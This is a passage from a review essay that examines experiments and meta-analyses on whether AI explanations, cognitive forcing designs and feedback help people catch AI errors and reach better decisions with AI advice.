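The simulation scores did not indicate that people would catch more of the AI's errors with one kind of explanation than with the other. The scores were also low, given that participants could see the true fat content and would have predicted about 75% of the answers by assuming that the AI was always right. In the decision task, participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients but missed more of its errors, so a designer who chose the explanation they trusted more would have chosen the worse one for catching errors.

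Explanations seemed to improve decisions overall. Buçinca and colleagues report accuracy of 46% without the AI, 68% with its advice and 74% with advice and explanations. The gain from 68% to 74% is less certain than its p-value of .02 implies, because only 19 people saw advice without explanations and the test appears to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

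### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that accepting all its answers would not be the best policy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 law school admission questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Participants earned more for correct answers, and those judging reviews received a bonus if more than 90% of their answers were correct, which they could not achieve by simply following the AI.

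The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. This was enough for people and the AI together to outperform either alone in all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people working with the AI scored 89%. When the screen also highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, people scored 88%. None of the explanations, whether written by a person or generated by software, measurably improved performance over showing the confidence score.

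The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. On reviews the AI got wrong, explaining its answer raised participants' accuracy by 5 percentage points compared with showing only its confidence. Most people working without the AI had judged those reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, their understanding of the reviews protected them from the AI's mistakes, and the explanations may have had little effect.

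The researchers also tried explanations meant to encourage doubt when the AI was less confident. When the AI was confident, the screen showed only evidence for its answer. Otherwise, it also showed evidence for the alternative. People agreed less often with the uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve. In the less confident half of the reviews, the AI was still right on 18 of 25. Someone who became more sceptical of all 25 answers would therefore reject more right answers than wrong ones, unless they could tell which were wrong.

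Expert knowledge does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, 226 of these clinicians were in the group with explanations and 231 in the group without.

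Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations based on the patients' images. This gain combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations themselves helped. With predictions from a systematically biased model, accuracy fell 11.3 points below the baseline, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The result for the biased model matters more for oversight, because clinicians who are supposed to catch an AI's errors need explanations to work when the model is failing.

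In all these experiments, the designers decided what the explanation would contain. A user who can ask questions might get information more relevant to their doubts. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and decided again. The AI was right on seven of the ten.

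One group saw only the advice. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the features that mattered most, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction and a tool for trying out different applicants. A third got the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons. A fourth used the same chat, but it also referred to the features that participants had named as most important to their own decision. A fifth could type questions to a chat assistant built on the language model GPT-4, which retrieved the explanations and put them into words.

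| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat about own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

People who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often than people who saw only its advice, but they were not measurably more or less accurate. Relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which people kept their own correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong, was 0.57 with advice alone and between 0.11 and 0.29 with explanations. The AI gave only three wrong answers, so the measure is imprecise for any one person, but it was lower in all four groups that saw explanations.

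The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The scripted chats did not significantly improve understanding over the dashboard, and trust did not differ significantly between the two. Users of the dashboard and the scripted chats did find the AI more understandable and predictable than people who had only the advice did. The questionnaire counts this quality as part of trust.

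Participants who used GPT-4 did worst on the one behavioural measure of understanding, which compared the features they considered most important with those most important to the AI's predictions. They also had the lowest relative self-reliance, significantly lower than participants who used the dashboard. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. That is plausible, but they did not measure the illusion. They also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so its participants may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would normally even out.

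### Where heatmaps helped

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from two inspection tasks in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In a separate experiment, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw the AI's score, from 0 to 100, for how likely each image was to be free of defects or lesions. About half also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the image the AI identified as suspicious.

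In each task, 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, so someone who judged every image normal would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on images with a defect or lesion and the success rate on images without one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
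|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers followed more of the AI's right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones when they had heatmaps. Simply trusting the AI more would not have produced both changes. With heatmaps, 73% of the workers did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without a heatmap.

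Most of the gain came from workers overruling fewer of the AI's correct predictions. They overruled 6.5% of these without heatmaps and 1.4% with them. Even catching many more of the AI's errors could add little to the total gain, because its reported success rates imply that it was wrong on only about five of the 200 boards.

The radiologists' results are more ambiguous, because heatmaps led them to follow more wrong predictions as well as more right ones. The same would happen if the heatmaps had simply made the AI more convincing. The radiologists didn't find more lesions with heatmaps, and the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The reported rates imply that the share of healthy X-rays they flagged fell from about 32% to 23%.

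Whether this makes the radiologists better than the AI depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Their balanced accuracy with heatmaps was slightly higher than the AI's 82.2%, but they were right on only about 79% of all images, while the AI was right on about 90%. They caught lesions that the AI missed but raised many more false alarms. That may be a sensible tradeoff in medicine, since a missed lesion can be far more serious than an unnecessary scan.

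These results may differ from the earlier ones because the participants were experts. Senoner and colleagues argue that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. Yet when they repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Expertise may have added to the benefit, but most of the benefit did not depend on it. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were also experts, and explanations did not protect them.

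How easily people could check the explanation probably mattered more. A circuit board either has the right component in a given place or doesn't, and workers could compare it with an image of a faultless board. The heatmap showed them where to look, so they could check a suspected defect without searching the whole board. A highlighted area on a chest image is harder to use for deciding which of several diseases a patient has. The clinician may agree that the area looks abnormal and still not know whether the AI's diagnosis is right.

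This account fits the idea that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, but it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. It also doesn't mean that heatmaps help with medical images in general. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to be statistically significant.

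Senoner and colleagues say heatmaps make the AI's predictions easier to understand. But their results concern performance, and someone can use a heatmap to find a missing component without knowing anything about how the AI produced the heatmap. The factory result is therefore good evidence that the heatmaps helped, but much weaker evidence that they helped because people understood the AI better.

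### What changing the display can show

The effect of an explanation is easy to confuse with the effect of what people think about the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The AI had been 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Along with the AI's answer, 102 participants saw which features of the car had influenced it. Nobody learned during the experiment how well they were doing.

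The researchers called it a harmful consultation when someone gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. This happened about once per person across both groups. People corrected a wrong answer by following the AI only 0.6 times on average, so the advice slightly lowered their scores.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful consultations. But people who found the AI transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful consultations. On balance, people who found the AI more transparent made more mistakes by following its advice.

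Participants were randomly assigned to see an explanation or not, but their beliefs about whether the AI was transparent, competent or responsible were not randomized. They reported these beliefs after judging all 12 cars, so some may have followed the AI for other reasons and then described it as clear and competent to make sense of what they had done. The correlation between seeing an explanation and harmful consultation was 0.105, too weak to distinguish from zero with 200 people. The experiment therefore does not establish that explanations increased harmful consultation, although the paper presents this as a risk of explanations.

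He and colleagues' results raise a similar problem. Among people who saw explanations, those whose choice of most important features matched the AI's made more accurate decisions (r = 0.33), while those who felt that they understood the important features did not (r = 0.05). This difference may not mean that real understanding is more useful than the feeling of understanding, because participants who matched the AI's features also agreed with its advice more often (r = 0.47) and were less likely to keep their own right answers (r = −0.30). Someone who copied both the AI's answers and its reasons would produce the same pattern. They would also score well, because the AI was more accurate than most participants, even if they couldn't tell where it fails.

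Random assignment provides good evidence about the effect of a display as a whole. Siemens could use such evidence to decide whether to show heatmaps to its inspectors without knowing why the heatmaps work. But random assignment does not show that understanding the AI was responsible for the effect, because an explanation changes other things too. In He and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people with explanations spent 12 to 40 minutes longer on the study than those without.

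A finding of no difference is just as hard to interpret. In the apartment experiments, understanding the model may have helped people while the extra figures distracted them, leaving no visible benefit. There was still no advantage when the warning message reduced that distraction, which counts against this possibility. But the message also told people what was unusual about the apartment, which understanding the model might otherwise have helped them notice.

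Comparing real explanations with empty or random ones can separate some of these effects. To isolate the effect of understanding, researchers would need to vary what people know about the AI while showing everyone the same screen. Teaching one group about the AI before the task comes closer to this, although the lesson can also change how much people trust the AI.

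## Experiments that make people think before accepting advice

Most of the explanations described so far appeared beside the advice, where people could ignore them. Other experiments keep the same model but change what people must do before they can accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) took this approach from medicine and applied it to AI advice. Doctors interrupt their own quick judgements with steps called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and rules about excluding an alternative.

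Cognitive forcing is based on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions quickly, using shortcuts, and only occasionally deliberate because it takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people therefore seldom study each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. The cost-benefit model of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that designers should make answers easier to check, whereas cognitive forcing is meant to make people put in the effort anyway.

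### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. People chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from lists of about ten each. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

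Three designs delayed this help. In the first, people chose both ingredients themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers expected people to wonder why the AI disagreed and to read the explanation more closely. In the second, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, which gave them time to form a guess and check the explanation against it. In the third, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the researchers expected them to pay more attention to help they had asked for.

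In the comparison conditions, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or worked without AI. Each of the 199 participants worked under two of the study's conditions.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice of ingredient followed | – | 64% | 48% |
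| Best replacement made, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best replacement made, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped people find the right ingredient (an effect of 0.66 standard deviations) and reduced over-reliance (0.36). But they still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so designers can't use this experiment to choose between them.

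Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, forcing reduced the share of people who removed the right ingredient from about 72% to 67%. As with checking in general, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were more accurate. If those rough figures held for an AI that was right about 95% of meals, the drop would be almost four percentage points.

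Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. On average, though, people rated these designs clearly worse only on complexity. The correlations support the conclusion more strongly, because people who trusted or liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. But some of them may have been more trusting whichever design they used.

The benefit also seemed to depend on need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of people choosing the best replacement ingredient from 2% to 11% in the half who scored high on this trait. The increase in the other half, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, both halves improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).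 The researchers tested each half separately, so the results do not establish that one gained more than the other. People high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated the two about the same.

### When people abandon their first answer

People who decide before seeing an AI system's advice may still change their answer afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system gave an assessment that contradicted the statements.

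In that case, 66% of people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% of them gave the right verdict. That was not measurably better than the 34% among people who confirmed or changed the assessment without judging first.

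Only 25 of the 150 people simply adopted the AI's verdict, and the remaining figures imply that about 45% settled on a medium probability of guilt. A measure that counts only how often people follow wrong advice would miss this effect. Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases. The AI's assessment was wrong in three of the cases, and about 30% of people got all three right when they could see the assessment, whether or not they had made their own judgment before seeing it.

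People in He and colleagues' loan experiment also made their own decisions before seeing the AI's advice, but those who saw explanations still gave up many of their right answers. Deciding first therefore seems a weak safeguard on its own.

A more demanding version asks people to write down their reasons. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 21 people chose investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old. One AI assistant recommended funds. The other asked people to explain what they planned to buy or sell, then added comments to their text. The second assistant led to slightly better decisions but took more mental effort and offered fewer new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. With so few participants, the difference in results is only suggestive.

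### Partial explanations and forced questions

A designer can also leave out part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received an AI's suggestion with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

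Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This suggests that people benefited mostly from the information in the explanation, because partial explanations should have done better than full ones if the main benefit came from the effort of filling the gaps. Full explanations should be especially useful in these two tasks because people can check a suggestion by adding up the lengths along a path or rereading a sentence. People high in need for cognition again gained more from explanations.

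*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared explanations with cognitive forcing designs in decisions about meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six aids as well. The aids were a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's confidence, a request for the person's own confidence, questions to prompt reflection, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far. The paper classes the last four as cognitive forcing, although showing the AI's confidence gives people information without making them do anything.

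People again decided first, and again this did not protect them. When the AI was wrong, they gave up a right answer in 94 of 203 cases. The paper's results section reports clear gains in accuracy with confidence scores and visual explanations, and none with reflective questions or requests for people's own confidence. The abstract also reports a gain from confidence scores, but lists written explanations and performance charts instead of visual explanations. With 18 people per aid and a separate test for each group, the experiment cannot rank the six aids reliably, but it gives no sign that the questions improved decisions.

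The kind of question may matter, though. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 participants doing writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Adding the what-if question brought no clear benefit and may have done harm, although participants considered it the more helpful question.

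### Reasons for and against the advice

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. It draws attention to an alternative that a trusting user might not have considered, but it can also make a user doubt a correct answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tested an assistant that gives counter-explanations only when the user's trust is high and supporting explanations only when it is low.

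Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses based on lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In a first experiment without explanations, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

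In the trust-adaptive version, people saw supporting explanations if their last trust rating was 4 or lower. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, comes from these moments of low trust and compares people who received the explanations then with people who never received any. The reduction ranged from 9% to 38% across three settings: doctors, laypeople with an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy, and laypeople with an overconfident AI.

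The measure adds the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted. It covers only cases in which their first answer differed from the AI's. The figure therefore does not mean that people made 38% fewer mistakes.

On this measure, someone who switches to the AI's answer at random scores 100%, however often they switch. A score below 100% means that people switch more readily when the advice is right than when it is wrong. In a later test with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the score at moments of low or high trust was 83.5% without explanations and 68.2% with explanations matched to trust. Final accuracy in those cases was 58.4% without explanations and 67.8% with them.

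Showing people counter-explanations only when their trust was above 8 reduced total inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% at those moments. Showing either supporting explanations or counter-explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made doctors' final decisions less accurate.

Some of the apparent gain may have other causes. Explanations can change trust, and therefore which people and problems count as low-trust or high-trust later in the session, so the groups compared then may no longer be alike. People also had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation, so the measured effect of the explanation includes any effect of the pause.

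An assistant in everyday use would also need an estimate of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from what had happened in the session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated only moderately with people's trust ratings (r = 0.51), and none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. The assistant might have to keep asking users how much they trust it, and in many jobs nobody would learn straight away whether a decision was right.

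### Time, doubt and dislike

Making people think before they accept advice takes time even when the AI is right. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment added six and a half minutes to each block of 13 meals, with no measurable gain in overall accuracy. The delay could still be worthwhile if a missed error does serious harm, or if the aim is to learn, as when a tool makes novice programmers explain their reasoning before it shows them code.

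Users may also stop paying attention to the interruptions. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles of language models in decision-making, cites findings that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Other users may turn the feature off or choose another product. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate more friction but says consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. The experiments offer little evidence on whether users would abandon these systems, because participants could not remove the forced steps.

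Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would save time, but the system would have to predict which cases those are, for example from its own uncertainty.

### Better understanding or slower acceptance

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes designs that get users to consider the evidence for themselves from designs that help them understand the AI and its reliability, and puts cognitive forcing in the first group. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, Agudo and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Thomason fit that description. They measured decisions and ratings, but did not test how well people understood the AI.

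The meal experiment also lacked a group that had to think first but saw no explanation, so its results don't show whether people caught more errors by studying the explanation or by relying on what they already knew about food. The second is plausible, because people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason come closest to separating the effect of time to think from the effect of understanding the AI better. In one experiment with science questions, people with high trust in the AI had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice, with no added explanation. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. People learned nothing new about the AI from the pause, so better understanding of the system is unlikely to explain the improvement. They probably used the time to apply their own knowledge of science.

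For people with low trust, the researchers tried a ten-second pause before the advice, with a message that the AI was thinking. This did not help, but supporting explanations did. The explanations may therefore have done more than give people time to think. However, people read them after seeing the advice, and a pause at that point might have worked better than one before it. A direct test would give everyone the same pause after the advice and vary only whether they saw an explanation.

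It is also hard to measure how much people think during a pause. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, report that researchers have no simple way to measure mental engagement with a decision and propose developing a questionnaire. This could help show whether a forced step makes people think harder, but researchers would still need a separate test of what people understand about the AI.

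## What the pooled experiments show

Experiments on explanations have given conflicting results, and most had too few participants to detect a small effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because experiments measure performance in different units, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, for example, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

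### How much explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a meal is high in fat. It compared participants who received an AI's advice with an explanation to those who received the advice alone or worked without AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had made the same comparisons using nine articles.

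| Effect on accuracy (95% interval) | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice compared with no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice compared with advice alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People did much better with explained advice than without AI, but nearly all of that gain came from the advice. If task scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, Haag's estimates are about five points for explained advice over no AI and less than one point for explained advice over advice alone. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Most experiments on explanations have had a few hundred participants in total, so it isn't surprising that many found no difference.

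The two meta-analyses have similar results partly because they include some of the same experiments, such as those of Bansal and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues. However, Schemmer and colleagues counted the AI's confidence score as an explanation, while Haag treated advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation. Some of Haag's comparisons therefore measure the effect of adding an explanation when people can already see the AI's confidence score.

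The effect of explanations can vary widely between experiments even when the average is close to zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in another experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59, a clear harm, to 0.74, a clear benefit. In Haag's larger collection, much of the variation came from a few unusual results. Removing five of the 68 comparisons barely changed the average but reduced the share of variation that chance could not explain from 50% to 15%. So explanations made little difference in most of these experiments, but they can help a great deal in a particular setting, as heatmaps did in the Siemens factory.

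Even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in assigning participants, excluding them or reporting results distorted its findings. The estimated benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. The low-risk estimate was not statistically significant, but its interval, from −0.04 to 0.14, is compatible with a small benefit.

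Haag's standard for low risk was also fairly lenient. A study with no other problem could meet it without a published analysis plan. Such plans make it harder to choose the most favourable result afterwards, so the low-risk group may still include some selective reporting.

No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. Compared with advice alone, the effect on performance was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The intervals for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) are wide enough that either could be noticeably better or worse than feature-based explanations. The data are therefore too imprecise to support Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance.

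Haag suggests that performance depends on how well the form of an explanation fits the task. This resembles Fok and Weld's argument about verification and could explain why the same type of explanation helps in one experiment and fails in another. But Haag didn't rate how well each explanation fitted its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test the idea.

### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of just under 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section. "Weak" seems more accurate, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

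A correlation r between seeing an explanation and trusting the AI can be converted to a standardised difference d. If half the people saw explanations and half did not, the formula is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = 0.196 converts to d = 0.40, more than four times Haag's estimate of how much explanations add to accuracy. This difference does not by itself establish that explanations do far more for trust than for performance.

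The comparison is rough, though, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies and the conversion assumes that each correlation compares people who saw explanations with people who did not. If a study instead asked people to rate how well the system explained itself and how much they trusted it, those who liked the system might have rated both highly. The results also varied widely, with about 78% of the variation due to differences between studies rather than chance.

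More trust is also not necessarily an improvement, unlike higher accuracy. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and a correlation with the level of trust can't show whether people trusted accurate systems more than inaccurate ones. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more followed it more often, but they were less likely to keep their own right answers when the AI was wrong. If this is common, explanations could raise trust substantially but hardly change average accuracy, because following more wrong advice would offset the gains from following more right advice. Confirming this would require a meta-analysis of experiments that measured trust and reliance on both right and wrong advice in the same people.

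### Comparing people and AI with the better of the two

Haag's comparisons do not show whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People did better with AI than alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). But on average the two together did not achieve human-AI synergy, because they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

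One set of experiments in the collection shows how both results can be true. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Using the AI raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but accepting all its answers would have raised it by another four. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

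Across all the experiments, synergy was positive (0.46) when people were better at the task than the AI and negative (−0.54) when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the useful knowledge is mainly knowledge of the task. A simpler explanation is that checking the AI's answers helps less when the AI is more accurate. Both explanations may be true, and this comparison cannot distinguish between them.

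Synergy did not differ measurably between conditions with and without explanations, or with and without confidence scores. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore advise researchers to focus less on these features and more on which tasks people and AI do together and how they divide the work. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's because they compared results across experiments that also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems, while Haag compared groups within the same experiment.

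The average loss also doesn't mean that organisations should remove people from decisions whenever an AI is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that involving people may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if this lowers overall accuracy. Most of the experiments used a single measure, such as the share of correct answers, that treats every mistake as equally serious.

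### Learning from feedback

Most participants in these experiments never learned whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to the pessimistic conclusion about explanations in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. An explanation might become useful only after a person has seen which kinds of explanation accompany right answers and which accompany wrong ones, and people have little chance to learn this if they never see the right answers.

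Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers and recorded which experiments gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answers as they worked. Only ten papers included it. They then compared synergy with and without feedback.

| | No feedback: synergy (95% interval) | Feedback: synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 results | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 results |
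| AI advice without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 results | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 results |

When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better than the better of the two alone, but the interval includes zero. Among results with explanations, the estimated difference between feedback and no feedback was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations.

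None of the 74 papers described an experiment that randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to. The experiments with feedback may therefore have had better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other feature of the studies, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But several features together could still have produced the difference. The researchers describe their results as correlational.

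Bansal and colleagues' experiments show how this could happen. Their participants received feedback and achieved synergy, but explanations did not measurably improve performance over showing the AI's confidence score alone. The experiments also used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which made synergy easier to achieve. They still count as evidence that explanations and feedback are associated with synergy.

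An experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and they too received feedback. According to Haag's summary, the AI's predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations made no significant difference. If feedback were enough to make explanations useful, people with explanations should have done better than people without them in both cases.

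There is somewhat more direct evidence that people can learn from experience with an AI. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies that had published participants' individual decisions in the order they were made. Over time, participants followed a more accurate AI more closely, but only if they had informative signals to learn from. This does not show that explanations helped them learn.

If feedback does help, people might be learning where the AI tends to fail, which would improve their understanding of the system, or they might be learning to do the task better themselves, since feedback also tells them the right answers. An experiment could separate these two effects by randomly assigning both explanations and feedback, then testing how well people predict the AI's errors and how well they do the task without the AI. A positive result would still be hard to apply to decisions such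 as bail or lending, where the outcome may take years to appear.

### Short tasks and older systems

The meta-analyses provide little evidence about how people use AI over weeks or months at work. According to Berger and colleagues' coding, all 370 results in the 2024 collection came from artificial settings rather than routine practice, and 332 came from single-session experiments. People typically made 30 decisions. About 85% of the results involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and only about 10% involved creating something, such as text or an image. Results for creation tasks were more promising (0.19), but there were only 34 of them and the interval was wide (−0.09 to 0.48).

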